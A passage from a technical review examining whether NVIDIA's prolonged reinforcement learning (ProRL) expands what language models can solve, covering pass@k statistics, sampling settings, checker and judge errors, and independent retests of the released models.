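Yue and colleagues used a coefficient ten times as large and never changed their reference model. They started from a model with no fine-tuning, and NVIDIA accepts that the argument against a penalty applies to such models. The two teams also measured different things, and neither tested the other's finding. A penalty could preserve entropy, which is an average over all the tokens a model writes, and still leave the model unable to solve a few hard problems, so the results are compatible.

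The KL penalty reduced coverage in Yue and colleagues' experiment, which is surprising. The starting model solved more problems than the trained models when given many attempts, so staying closer to it should have helped. The theory of Huang and colleagues explains how a penalty towards the starting model can fail to protect coverage, but not why adding one would reduce it. The result comes from one comparison on one model, and it needs repeating with different coefficients, and with and without resets, before it can be treated as evidence against KL penalties in general.

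He and colleagues challenge NVIDIA's recipe more directly, because they used the same starting model. They trained it for 4,380 steps with clip-higher as the only special technique, without a KL penalty, resets, dynamic sampling or mid-run changes to the settings. Entropy did not collapse, fluctuating between 1.0 and 1.6 in the later stages, and rewards rose without long plateaus. The model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks, against 53.1% for ProRL v2, with about half the estimated computation. ProRL v2 also had to learn four other domains, so the scores do not show that the simpler recipe is better overall. However, the run shows that training from this starting model can stay stable for thousands of steps without a KL penalty or resets, at least when all the training problems are mathematical. He and colleagues measured only single-attempt accuracy, so they did not test whether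 the penalty and the resets affect which problems a model can solve in many attempts.

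## What NVIDIA claimed for prolonged training

NVIDIA claimed that ProRL models learned to solve new problems, which doesn't always happen even when a run stays stable for thousands of steps. The title of the May 2025 paper that introduced the method states that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries", meaning that it increases coverage.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the ProRL team argued that earlier experiments covered too few domains and stopped before real exploration could begin. Yue and colleagues' longest run did stop at 450 steps, less than a quarter of the length of ProRL v1. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports ProRL's conclusion that prolonged training can enable a model to solve problems the starting model could not solve even with extensive sampling.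 *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker claim, that ProRL expanded what the model could do on tasks where the starting model performed poorly, specifically "letter-formed 2D puzzles" from Reasoning Gym. This claim is weaker because a model that performs poorly on a task may still solve it occasionally.

### What the August 2025 posts assert

In a post on ProRL v2, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say they wanted to go beyond "re-sampling familiar solutions" and expand what the model can discover. They write that short runs had earned reinforcement learning a reputation as "temperature distillation". The phrase is a comparison to lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model give its likeliest answers more often but adds no ability.

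NVIDIA's blog post on ProRL v2 goes further and presents the expansion as a result. Its text supports the separate claims very unevenly:

| Claim | Supporting numbers |
|---|---|
| Pass@1 rises over thousands of steps | None in the text, but a later NVIDIA post gives scores at 2,000 and 3,000 steps |
| Pass@k rises too | None, and no value of k |
| The model achieves "strong pass rates" on tasks where starting models always failed | None, and no task names or number of attempts |
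| Longer training expands coverage more than a larger model alone would | None |

The post also cites lower overlap between the model's outputs and pretraining text as a sign of novelty, again without a figure.

The missing value of k matters a great deal because the same improvement can look like a new ability when k is small and an existing one when k is large. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a thousand to one in ten. The chance of solving it at least once goes from 1.6% to 81% with 16 attempts, but only from 98% to nearly 100% with 4,096. Yue and colleagues found that trained models usually outperformed their starting models until somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. A rise in pass@8 would therefore fit their findings, while a rise in pass@1,024 would count against them. NVIDIA writes that starting models failed "even with aggressive sampling",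 which suggests many attempts but doesn't give a number.

### The gains in single-attempt accuracy

NVIDIA's best-documented results concern average performance. *Scaling Up RL*, the July 2025 report, compares the trained model with its starting model in five domains. It gives one set of gains in its introduction and conclusion, and slightly different figures for three domains in its results section:

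| Domain | Gain in introduction and conclusion (points) | Gain in results section (points) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14.7 | 15.7 | Pass@1 |
| Programming | 13.9 | No average given | Pass@1 |
| Logic puzzles | 54.8 | No average given | Average partial credit |
| Science and technology | 25.1 | 25.9 | Pass@1 |
| Following instructions | 18.1 | 22.0 | Average partial credit |

The report does not explain the differences. They are too small to change the overall conclusion, except perhaps in instruction following, where the gap is almost four points.

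The introduction calls all five figures improvements in pass@1, but the evaluation section says that puzzles and instruction following were scored by average reward from a checker that can award partial credit. The largest gain, on puzzles, is therefore not strictly a rise in the share of puzzles solved, since a model can raise the average by going from no credit to half credit on a puzzle it still doesn't solve.

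The puzzle test had 100 held-out examples of each of 96 kinds of puzzle, and progress varied greatly between kinds. The report says the model often made no meaningful progress in four categories: abstract grid puzzles (ARC), code, cognition and games. NVIDIA's researchers attribute these failures to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. They suggest that the model may need more fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can help, even though the method is meant to take a model beyond its starting abilities. The differences were still large a thousand steps later. According to a table in *BroRL*, ProRL v2 scored 97.2% on algebra puzzles and 91.6% on geometry, but 25.7% on games and 5.0% on ARC.

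The extra thousand steps brought modest gains overall. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, a post from November 2025, gives average scores for both released models. The average rose from 60.1 to 61.7 in mathematics, from 51.4 to 52.0 in programming, and from 59.1 to 61.3 on Reasoning Gym. NVIDIA had written in August that performance "continually improves with more RL training steps", but wrote in November that the team had eventually "hit a wall".

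### Why pass@1 cannot measure coverage

On a benchmark of 100 problems, pass@1 rises by 15 points if the model goes from solving 50 of the problems half the time to solving those 50 problems 80% of the time. It rises by the same amount if the model goes from never solving 15 problems to always solving them, but only this second change increases coverage.

*BroRL* points out that if training raised the success rate on some problems and lowered it on none, average pass@k would have to rise at every k. But a higher average pass@1 does not show that no problem got worse, because large gains on some problems can hide losses on others. Even if no problem got worse, the rise at large k may be too small to detect.

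*Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked pass@1 and pass@1,024 during the early part of a reinforcement learning run on a model with about a trillion parameters. Pass@1,024 rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The pass@1 curve alone would not have shown when coverage stopped growing.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, picked out 29 school word problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. The "before" answers came from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the likeliest next token. When they sampled the starting model instead, it was right on 23.5% of single attempts and solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts, so none of the apparent gains expanded coverage at that budget. These problems were easy and the result may not hold for hard ones, but Wu, Xuan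 and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found something similar when they retested ProRL on a hard graph-colouring puzzle. ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles in one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts.

The July report contains no pass@k results. NVIDIA sampled 16 responses per problem for each model, so it could have reported pass@k for k up to 16 and listed the problems that only one of the models solved.

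### The argument in five steps

The claim that prolonged training extended what the model can do rests on an argument that NVIDIA's posts do not spell out:

1. The trained model solves a problem within a stated number of attempts.
2. The starting model does not solve it within the same number of attempts.
3. The starting model fails because of its reasoning, and not because of its answer format or a fault in the checker.
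4. Prolonged training caused the change.
5. Reinforcement learning therefore extended what the model can do.

**Success and failure at the same budget.** Steps 1 and 2 together describe expansion. Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, test for it by giving both models the same problems, budget, sampling settings and checker. The settings need particular care because pass@k is sensitive to them, according to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which treats pass@k as an informative but incomplete guide to what a model can do.

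A single success by the trained model is weak evidence because a checker that looks only at the final answer can pass invalid reasoning. The "strong pass rates" that NVIDIA describes would be much better evidence, since a model would not guess a complicated answer correctly in most of its attempts. Showing that the starting model fails requires many attempts and an exact count of them. In the AceReason-Nemotron case, 64 attempts were too few. NVIDIA's August post doesn't identify any problem or give the number of attempts, so nobody could repeat the test from the post alone.

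A checker may reject a correct answer because the model put it in the wrong place. To test for this, Du and colleagues graded the same responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct twice, once strictly and once ignoring format. A short period of reinforcement learning raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share of responses with the required answer markers from 9.2% to 53.3%. Accuracy ignoring format changed much less, so most of the apparent improvement was better formatting. When they continued training from the point where progress seemed to have stopped, 2,000 more steps raised accuracy ignoring format from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training did improve the model's reasoning.

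NVIDIA's puzzle results need the same check, because its researchers noticed that the starting model regularly used the wrong answer format. Since a formatting habit affects every puzzle of a given kind, it could make a model appear to fail an entire task, which is the pattern NVIDIA cites as evidence of a breakthrough. The July report doesn't include puzzle scores that ignore format.

The ideal evidence that prolonged training lets a model solve new problems would be two runs that differ only in length, with large-budget tests along the way. If the newly solved problems appear within the first few hundred steps, the training mattered but its length did not. NVIDIA also changed the data, context length and number of rollouts during its runs. Sun and colleagues add that large, mixed training sets make it hard to tell why a model acquired a new strategy.

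They built a cleaner test around Manufactoria, a discontinued computer game in which players design factories that sort robots. They rewrote it as a programming task in a syntax they invented, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of these problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none in 128 attempts per problem. Ordinary GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 failed because there were no successes to learn from. So the team first rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, and after about 100 steps switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the problems for roughly 450 more steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

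This supports NVIDIA's complaint about short experiments, because a run that ended after 400 steps of the second phase would have looked like a failure. But longer training alone was not enough, because the model needed partial credit to find its first complete solutions. NVIDIA gave partial credit for programs and puzzles too, so some of what it attributes to prolonged training could come from the design of the rewards.

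NVIDIA claims that prolonged training made some previously unsolved problems solvable and that it raised pass@k across a benchmark. A few well-checked cases are enough to support the first claim. The second needs more evidence, because the problems gained must outnumber the problems lost. For example, a model could gain ten puzzles that its starting model never solved and lose thirty mathematics problems that the starting model solved occasionally. NVIDIA's first claim would then be true even though coverage had narrowed, as Yue and colleagues argue.

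People can also disagree about what counts as extending an ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that, without exploration from outside the model, RLVR mainly reweights responses that the model already samples. On that view, even a well-documented expansion might consist of very rare responses that training has made common. The distinction matters little to someone who can make a hundred attempts, because a problem that the model used to solve once in a million attempts, and now solves once in ten, has become solvable. It matters more for NVIDIA's stated aim of discovery, because a solution that the starting model would eventually have written differs in kind from one that training had to build up from partial successes.

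## What it means that a model never solves a problem

NVIDIA's claim that its starting model always failed on certain tasks could mean three things. The model may have had exactly zero probability of producing a correct answer. It may have had a probability so small that no practical number of attempts would include a success. Or it may have failed only in the sampled attempts, and a few thousand more would have included a success. An experiment shows only a run of failures, and how much that run proves depends on its length, the sampling settings and the reliability of the checker.

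### Why the probability is almost never zero

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the score of token $v$. An exponential is always positive, so even a token with a very low score has some probability. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model gives some probability to every finite response that the generation rules permit. That includes every correct solution to every problem, so in this sense reinforcement learning can never add a response that was impossible before.

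The conclusion is not very informative, because it applies equally to a model with random weights. A program that picked tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 150,000 would write a given ten-token answer about once in $10^{52}$ attempts. Yue and colleagues accept that picking tokens at random would eventually solve any problem, but they argue that starting models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is few enough for researchers to run.

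Sampling settings can still make a probability exactly zero. Both teams used a top-p of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach 95% and discards the rest. They also used a temperature of 0.6, which sampling software usually applies before top-p. Suppose a solution depends on one step with two options, and the model gives the right option a probability of 10%. The temperature cuts this to about 2.5% and top-p then removes it, so the model cannot take that step however many times it tries. If training raises the 10% to 20%, the temperature cuts it to about 9%, and top-p keeps it. A modest change in the model would then look like a change from impossible to possible.

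Length limits can have the same effect. Yue and colleagues stopped mathematics responses at 16,384 tokens and Wu and colleagues at 32,768, so a model that needs 20,000 tokens to reach an answer could succeed only under the second limit. A score of zero describes a model under particular settings, and those settings make a problem unsolvable only if they block every route to a correct answer. Loosening the settings doesn't always help, since Yue and colleagues found that their starting model did worse at temperatures above 1.0 because its text became less coherent.

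### A threshold for practical access

Wu and colleagues therefore define access to a problem by a threshold. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a single response to problem $x$, sampled under stated settings, passes the checker. The accessible problems at threshold $\epsilon$ are

$$A_\epsilon=\{x : s(x)>\epsilon\}$$

The probability $s(x)$ is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses. Any particular correct response can be extremely unlikely. For example, a response of 1,000 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has a probability of about $10^{-46}$. The problem can still be easy because there are many ways to write a correct response. Training makes a problem accessible when it raises $s(x)$ above $\epsilon$, even though correct responses were already possible.

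The threshold has no natural value and depends on how many attempts someone is willing to make. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 0.001 to 0.5, the problem becomes accessible at a threshold of 0.01, but it was already accessible at a threshold of 0.0001.

Researchers cannot observe $s$ directly, so they sample. With $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-s)^n$. If all $n$ attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is

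$$u_n=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A model with a success rate above $u_n$ would fail all $n$ times less than 5% of the time. The table gives the chance of seeing a success at four true success rates, and the upper bound if there is none:

| Attempts | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Upper bound after no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 92.4% | 22.6% | 2.5% | 0.03% | 1.16% |
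| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 64.1% | 9.7% | 0.1% | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 55.9% | 0.8% | 0.037% |
| 16,384 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 80.6% | 1.6% | 0.018% |

If a model solves a problem in one of every thousand attempts on average, 256 attempts will all fail more than three times in four, while 8,192 attempts will almost always include a success. This affects claims that training narrows the set of problems a model can solve as much as claims that training expands it. Yue and colleagues report that more Minerva problems had a measured accuracy of zero after training, and they describe this as an increase in unsolvable problems. They sampled 128 responses per Minerva problem, so a measured zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%.

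Rare successes also make lists of gained and lost problems unstable. If a model solves each of 100 problems once in 10,000 attempts on average, a test with 8,192 attempts per problem would find about 56 of them solved. A second test of the same model would also find about 56, but about 25 problems would be solved only in the first test and about 25 only in the second. If the second test were instead run on a trained model with unchanged success rates, the comparison would still show about 25 cases of expansion and 25 of shrinkage. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the set of solved problems varies between draws.

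A single success by the trained model against none by the starting model is therefore weak evidence. If the two models have the same low success rate and the same budget, one success is equally likely to come from either. Five successes against none are more convincing, because the chance that all five would come from the trained model is then one in 32. But even five against none is too lenient a standard for someone who searches hundreds of problems for such cases.

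### When a success is not a solution

More attempts also give a model more chances to pass the checker without solving the problem. On AIME, 8,192 random guesses would include the right answer to any given problem about 99.97% of the time, and would probably include the right answers to all 30. Wu and colleagues found that with 8,192 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got the right answer to every AIME 2025 problem, as did AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which other NVIDIA researchers had trained from it, but these scores are not evidence that either model reasoned soundly on every problem.

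The models were not guessing uniformly, however. Both missed the same two AIME 2024 problems in all 8,192 attempts, which a uniform guesser would almost never do. A model's mistakes tend to produce the same few numbers, so a lucky answer is likely only if one of those numbers is correct. Starting models may get lucky more often because their answers vary more. Across 32 responses to each AIME 2024 problem, Wu and colleagues found that the spread of final answers was equivalent to about nine equally common answers for ProRL's starting model and three or four for ProRL.

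Checker errors accumulate in the same way. If a checker wrongly accepts one incorrect response in 10,000, a model with 8,192 attempts has a 56% chance of getting credit for a problem it cannot solve. With 256 attempts, the chance is 2.5%. Wu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to grade answers to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They sampled up to 2,048 responses per question. With 2,048 responses, the same error rate would wrongly give credit for about 18.5% of the questions the model cannot answer. Real errors are probably less evenly spread, since a checker may always accept one particular wrong answer and reject all the others. A model that gives more varied answers is then more likely to produce the wrong answer the checker accepts.

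A checker can also correctly accept an answer but miss the bad reasoning behind it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give an example from AIME 2024. The problem asks for the greatest number that is less than $BD^2$ for every rhombus $ABCD$ whose corners lie on the hyperbola $x^2/20-y^2/24=1$ and whose diagonals cross at the origin. Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, wrongly assumed that the rhombus had to be a square. A correct calculation for a square gives 960, but the model also used the wrong coordinates for a point on the curve, which halved its result to 480, the correct answer to the problem.

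This was not a random guess, and the model might repeat the same two mistakes often enough that the problem appears reliably solved when measured by pass@k. This difficulty affects programs and puzzles less. If a checker tests every part of a solution, as it can in a graph-colouring puzzle, a solution that passes is correct however the model found it.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

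Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which counts a response only if both its answer and the reasoning written before it, called the chain of thought (CoT), are correct. It uses the standard pass@k formula but replaces the number of correct answers with the number of these responses.

The team could not read so many responses by hand, so it had DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, judge each one three times. The team reported results under three rules, which required at least one approval, a majority, or all three.

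The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-32B, the model trained from it. The starting model caught up with the trained model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 when measured by pass@k as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead by CoT-Pass@k at every budget up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which came out after the starting model's training data ended, so that model could not have memorised the problems. Using CoT-Pass@k made less difference on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the starting model could find correct solutions given enough attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva.

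Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for correct answers alone could improve reasoning. They assume that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability $a$, incorrect reasoning does so with a lower probability $b$, and a share $p$ of the model's responses contain correct reasoning. In a large group of rollouts, the average GRPO advantages are then

$$\frac{(1-p)(a-b)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct reasoning,}\qquad -\frac{p(a-b)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for incorrect reasoning,}$$

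where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $a$ is 0.9, $b$ is 0.2 and $p$ is 0.3, the averages are about 1.0 and −0.43, so training makes correct reasoning more common. But the argument needs a group that contains both successes and failures, so it does not cover problems that the model never solves in training. It also fails wherever a flawed method reaches the right answer as often as a sound one does.

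This effect was limited in the team's own training run. After about 400 steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly nearly every time. But on a typical one of those questions, the judge still found errors in the reasoning behind about 30% of the correct answers. Once every rollout in a group has a correct answer, the question provides no training signal for GRPO, so further training on it cannot remove those errors.

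ProRL's starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so the more relevant comparison is between Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and the model it was trained from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned from them too. Wen and colleagues tested both on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and found no clear difference when the models had many attempts at each problem, even when the researchers graded the reasoning. They suggest that the starting model may already have had most of the reasoning skills that this kind of training can teach. So lucky answers by starting models can explain some of the apparent narrowing when those models had no fine-tuning, but this result gives no reason to expect that lucky answers are hiding an expansion in mathematics for models like ProRL.

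The result was different in programming, where AceReason-Nemotron-7B beat its starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that training expanded the range of problems the model could solve, since a program is unlikely to pass its tests by luck. Wu and colleagues tested the same two models with 2,048 attempts and found almost no difference. The starting model solved 62.8% of version 5 and 64.1% of version 6, while the trained model solved 62.5% and 63.4%. The extra attempts may have let the starting model catch up, or differences in the two teams' test settings may explain the disagreement.

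The most serious objection to CoT-Pass@k is that the judge may not be checking the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning or the final answer, then repeated the procedure with the original instructions and three judgments per response. Errors in the reasoning barely changed how often any of the judges accepted a response, and the original judge also accepted most of the wrong answers. The verdicts depended mainly on whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. When a model's answers are mostly correct, such a judge accepts nearly all of them, and CoT-Pass@k becomes almost the same as pass@k. The average difference between the two measures fell from 19.7 points in one generation of models to 4.1 in the next.

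Long reasoning can itself make a judge model more likely to accept an answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. In one test, only about 36% of the answers were correct, but Qwen3-8B accepted 63.8% when given the answers alone and 93.6% when also given the reasoning. The test had the model judge answers rather than steps, so it is indirect evidence about CoT-Pass@k, but it suggests that a fluent explanation makes a judge of this size more lenient.

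Repeating the judgment does not solve this. Requiring three approvals would cut a judge's rate of wrongly accepting bad responses from 10% to 0.1% if its errors were independent, but a model that misses an error once will probably miss it again. Wen and colleagues inspected some verdicts by hand and agreed with the judge. But they concentrated on problems where the judge had rejected all of a model's few correct answers, so their check was better at finding unfair rejections than overlooked errors.

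The gap on AIME may also partly reflect how fully each model writes out its reasoning. The judge's instructions list missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so a short but valid solution could fail. On AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues measured an average response of about 1,250 tokens for Qwen2.5-32B and 6,900 for the trained version. The hyperbola example shows that some of the starting model's successes are spurious, but the audit doesn't establish how large the real gap is.

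A simpler way to exclude lucky answers is to require more than one success. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, which counts a problem only if the model's success rate reaches a threshold τ. This is close to Wu and colleagues' definition of access, but with a threshold high enough to matter for reliability. At a threshold of 10%, a model gets no credit for an AIME answer it guesses once in a thousand attempts, and no judge has to read the reasoning. But the model also gets no credit for a valid solution it finds that rarely. Because reinforcement learning mainly turns low success rates into high ones, a high threshold favours trained models and is a poor test of whether the starting model could solve the problem at all.

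### From one in a million to one in two

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts before training and in half of its attempts after training. People disagree about whether this is a new ability.

The best argument that training has not discovered anything comes from the mathematics of an idealised update, which rewards correct responses and penalises moving away from a fixed starting model. Wu and colleagues show that this update multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, here about 500,000, so a solution that was twice as common as another before training is still twice as common afterwards. Someone could get the same mix of solutions by sampling the starting model and discarding everything the checker rejects. On this view, the benefit of training is that it saves a great deal of time. There is also no particular success rate at which the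 model goes from being unable to solve the problem to being able to.

However, the same reasoning would credit very weak models with almost every ability. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, gives some probability above zero to every proof short enough for it to write, but nobody would say that it can prove difficult theorems. Reliability is a large part of what people mean by an ability. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 96.6%, it completes the solution about half the time, so it can now carry out the whole procedure even though none of the steps is new.

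Wu and colleagues suggest that something like this happened on a few Reasoning Gym tasks. On one kind of graph-colouring puzzle, the starting model solved none with one attempt and 90% with 4,096, while ProRL solved 88% with one attempt. They hypothesize that training may have taught the model to combine steps it could already do separately, but they did not test this.

Discarding wrong answers also requires a way to check them, which people don't have when they ask a question whose answer they don't know. One correct response among a million is useless if nobody can recognise it, whereas if a model is right half the time, its most common answer will often be the correct one. Yue and colleagues say that they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical usefulness.

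The idealised update also leaves out how a real run could produce such a large improvement. ProRL v1's training used 60 to 120 rollouts per training problem on average. For a problem with a success rate of one in a million, the chance of any success in that many rollouts is about 0.01%. To improve on such a problem, the model would almost certainly have had to rely on partial credit or on what it learned from other problems. If it applied skills from other problems, it did more than repeat a rare success. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) treats performance on unseen tasks as another indicator of a model's limits, on the grounds that more capable models typically transfer better to them.

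A rise from one in a million to one in two should therefore count as a new ability in any practical sense. It would also count as expansion under Yue and colleagues' test, because their starting models had at most a few thousand attempts at a problem, and a model with a one-in-a-million success rate would nearly always fail them all. Yue and colleagues disagree with NVIDIA mainly about whether such cases occur and how many other problems the model stops solving in exchange. Current tests cannot confirm that a starting rate was as low as one in a million. If a starting model fails 16,384 times and the trained model succeeds half the time, the success rate has probably risen at least 2,700-fold, but the starting rate could have been one in ten thousand or one in ten billion.

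## Retesting the released models with thousands of attempts per problem

NVIDIA released the weights of both ProRL models, so other researchers could test whether prolonged training had increased coverage. Wu and colleagues did this in *The Invisible Leash?* (published in July 2025 and later revised) and found that both models had lost more solvable problems than they had gained. Four of the eight authors (Ximing Lu, Mingjie Liu, Yi Dong and Yejin Choi) had also worked on the paper that introduced ProRL.

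### Gains and losses on 3,404 questions

The main comparison used 13 benchmarks. Each model made 8,192 attempts at every mathematics question, 512 times as many as the 16 in *Scaling Up RL*, and 2,048 attempts at every question in other subjects. Mathematics alone took more than 12 million responses per model. The team then sorted the questions by which model had solved them at least once:

| | ProRL v1 | ProRL v2 |
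|---|---|---|
| Solved by both models (preserved) | 2,400 | 2,388 |
| Solved only by the trained model (gained) | 36 | 48 |
| Solved only by the starting model (lost) | 163 | 175 |
| Solved by neither | 805 | 793 |

The retention rate is the share of the starting model's solved questions that the trained model also solves. The discovery rate is the share of the trained model's solved questions that the starting model did not solve. If $P$, $G$ and $L$ are the numbers of preserved, gained and lost questions, then

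$$\text{retention}=\frac{P}{P+L},\qquad \text{discovery}=\frac{G}{P+G}$$

The starting model solved 2,563 questions. ProRL v2 solved 2,388 of those, a retention rate of 93.2%, and missed the other 175. It also solved 48 questions that the starting model did not, for a total of 2,436 and a discovery rate of 2.0% (48/2,436). For v1, the retention rate is 93.6% and the discovery rate is 1.5%.

Both trained models solved the same number of problems, 127 fewer than the starting model. v2 had 12 more gains and 12 more losses than v1. On these benchmarks and at these budgets, the counts contradict NVIDIA's claim that ProRL raised pass@k. They provide little evidence for or against its narrower claim, that ProRL solved tasks on which the starting model always failed, because the 3,404 questions include none of the Reasoning Gym puzzles on which ProRL improved most.

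The results for v1 varied a good deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| AIME 2025 | 20 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 497 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Minerva | 173 | 0 | 22 | 77 |
| OlympiadBench | 600 | 3 | 26 | 46 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 75 | 3 | 26 | 329 |
| SciBench (university science) | 616 | 10 | 35 | 31 |
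| LiveBench reasoning | 94 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| LiveBench language | 10 | 2 | 3 | 35 |
| LiveBench coding | 67 | 5 | 13 | 43 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 129 | 10 | 21 | 163 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 54 | 1 | 3 | 73 |

The starting model may have answered some of the lost questions correctly by luck. On AIME 2024, it solved 93.3% of the problems and ProRL solved 83.3%, but the gap is only three problems, and some correct answers could be lucky when a model gets 8,192 attempts at each. The LiveBench reasoning set includes puzzles about who is lying, each answered with three yes-or-no words. With only eight possible answers, a model that varies its responses will almost certainly hit the right one within 2,048 attempts. ProRL may have lost these puzzles only because it kept repeating the same wrong answer.

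The Minerva result is too lopsided to be chance, with 22 questions lost and none gained, but some of the losses could come from formatting. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, gave credit if any of the boxed answers in a response was correct. This lenient rule raised the scores of both starting and trained models, and it helped trained models especially on Minerva. A model that always writes its answer in a form the checker rejects gets no credit however often it tries, while a model whose format varies more will sometimes use an accepted form.

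The coding results are the most convincing evidence of lost coverage because they are the least affected by luck. Across the three coding benchmarks, ProRL v1 lost 37 problems and gained 16. If training had left the model's success rates unchanged, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

### The same test on puzzles

Wu and colleagues tested Reasoning Gym puzzles separately. Because the starting model tended to use the wrong answer format, they made the instructions clearer and accepted more answer formats, such as fractions in a different notation or digits without spaces between them.

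Their results fall into three patterns. On some tasks the starting model eventually catches up, on others it overtakes ProRL, and on a third group ProRL is still ahead at the largest budget shown:

| Task | Starting model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Largest budget | Starting model at that budget | ProRL at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12.0% | 96.0% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
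| Dice probabilities | 0.0% | 18.0% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Leg counting | 4.0% | 28.0% | 1,024 | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Family relationships | 14.0% | 84.0% | 1,024 | 100% | 88.0% |
| Powers of numbers | 46.5% | 62.4% | 1,024 | 100% | 90.1% |
| arc_1d | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| boxnet | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0.0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |

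On some tasks, the starting model catches up when given enough attempts. One example is a graph-colouring puzzle, which asks for a colour for each point in a network so that no two linked points match. On the hard version, ProRL solved every puzzle within two attempts, while the starting model solved 80% within 32 attempts and 98% within 1,024. Training greatly reduced the number of attempts needed, but ProRL solved no puzzle that the starting model could not solve within 2,048 attempts.

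The dice task, which asks for the probability of rolling at least a given total, shows how testing with too few attempts can overstate what training added. With four attempts per puzzle, ProRL solved 82% of the puzzles and the starting model solved none. With 2,048 attempts, ProRL solved all of them and the starting model solved 54%, so 46% would still have seemed solvable only after training. With 8,192 attempts, the starting model solved them all too.

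On some tasks, the starting model overtakes ProRL when both get enough attempts. One is leg counting, which asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals. ProRL solved 28% of these puzzles with one attempt and 30% with two, then stayed at 30% through 1,024 attempts. The starting model drew level at 128 attempts and reached 40% at 1,024. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that this kind of crossing happens because RLVR pushes the success rate on some problems towards certainty and lowers it on others. ProRL solved a leg-counting puzzle almost at once or not at all, which fits this explanation well.

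The starting model's lead on this task is less impressive than its curve makes it look. Nearly all the scores are multiples of two per cent, which suggests a set of about 50 puzzles and a final gap of about five puzzles. The answers are also whole numbers, which a model can sometimes guess. Luck is an even more likely explanation for the results on the family relationships task, where each answer is a single word such as "aunt" or "grandfather" and 1,024 attempts are enough to try every likely word.

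When asked to calculate powers of numbers, such as 2.7 to the sixth power, the starting model solved every problem within 32 attempts, but ProRL stayed at 90.1% from eight attempts onwards. Guessing can't explain this result. ProRL may have repeated the same arithmetic errors. It may also have written some correct answers in a form that the checker rejected, because the team designed its extra formatting rules mainly around the starting model's habits.

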